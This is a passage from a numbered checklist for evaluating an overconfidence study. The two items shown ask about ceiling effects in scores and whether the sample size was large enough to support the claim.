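7. Could people have guessed too high, or were most scores already near the maximum?
8. Was the study large enough for its claim? A few hundred people per group can show a one-point difference in average overconfidence, but a change in the pattern usually takes more than a thousand.
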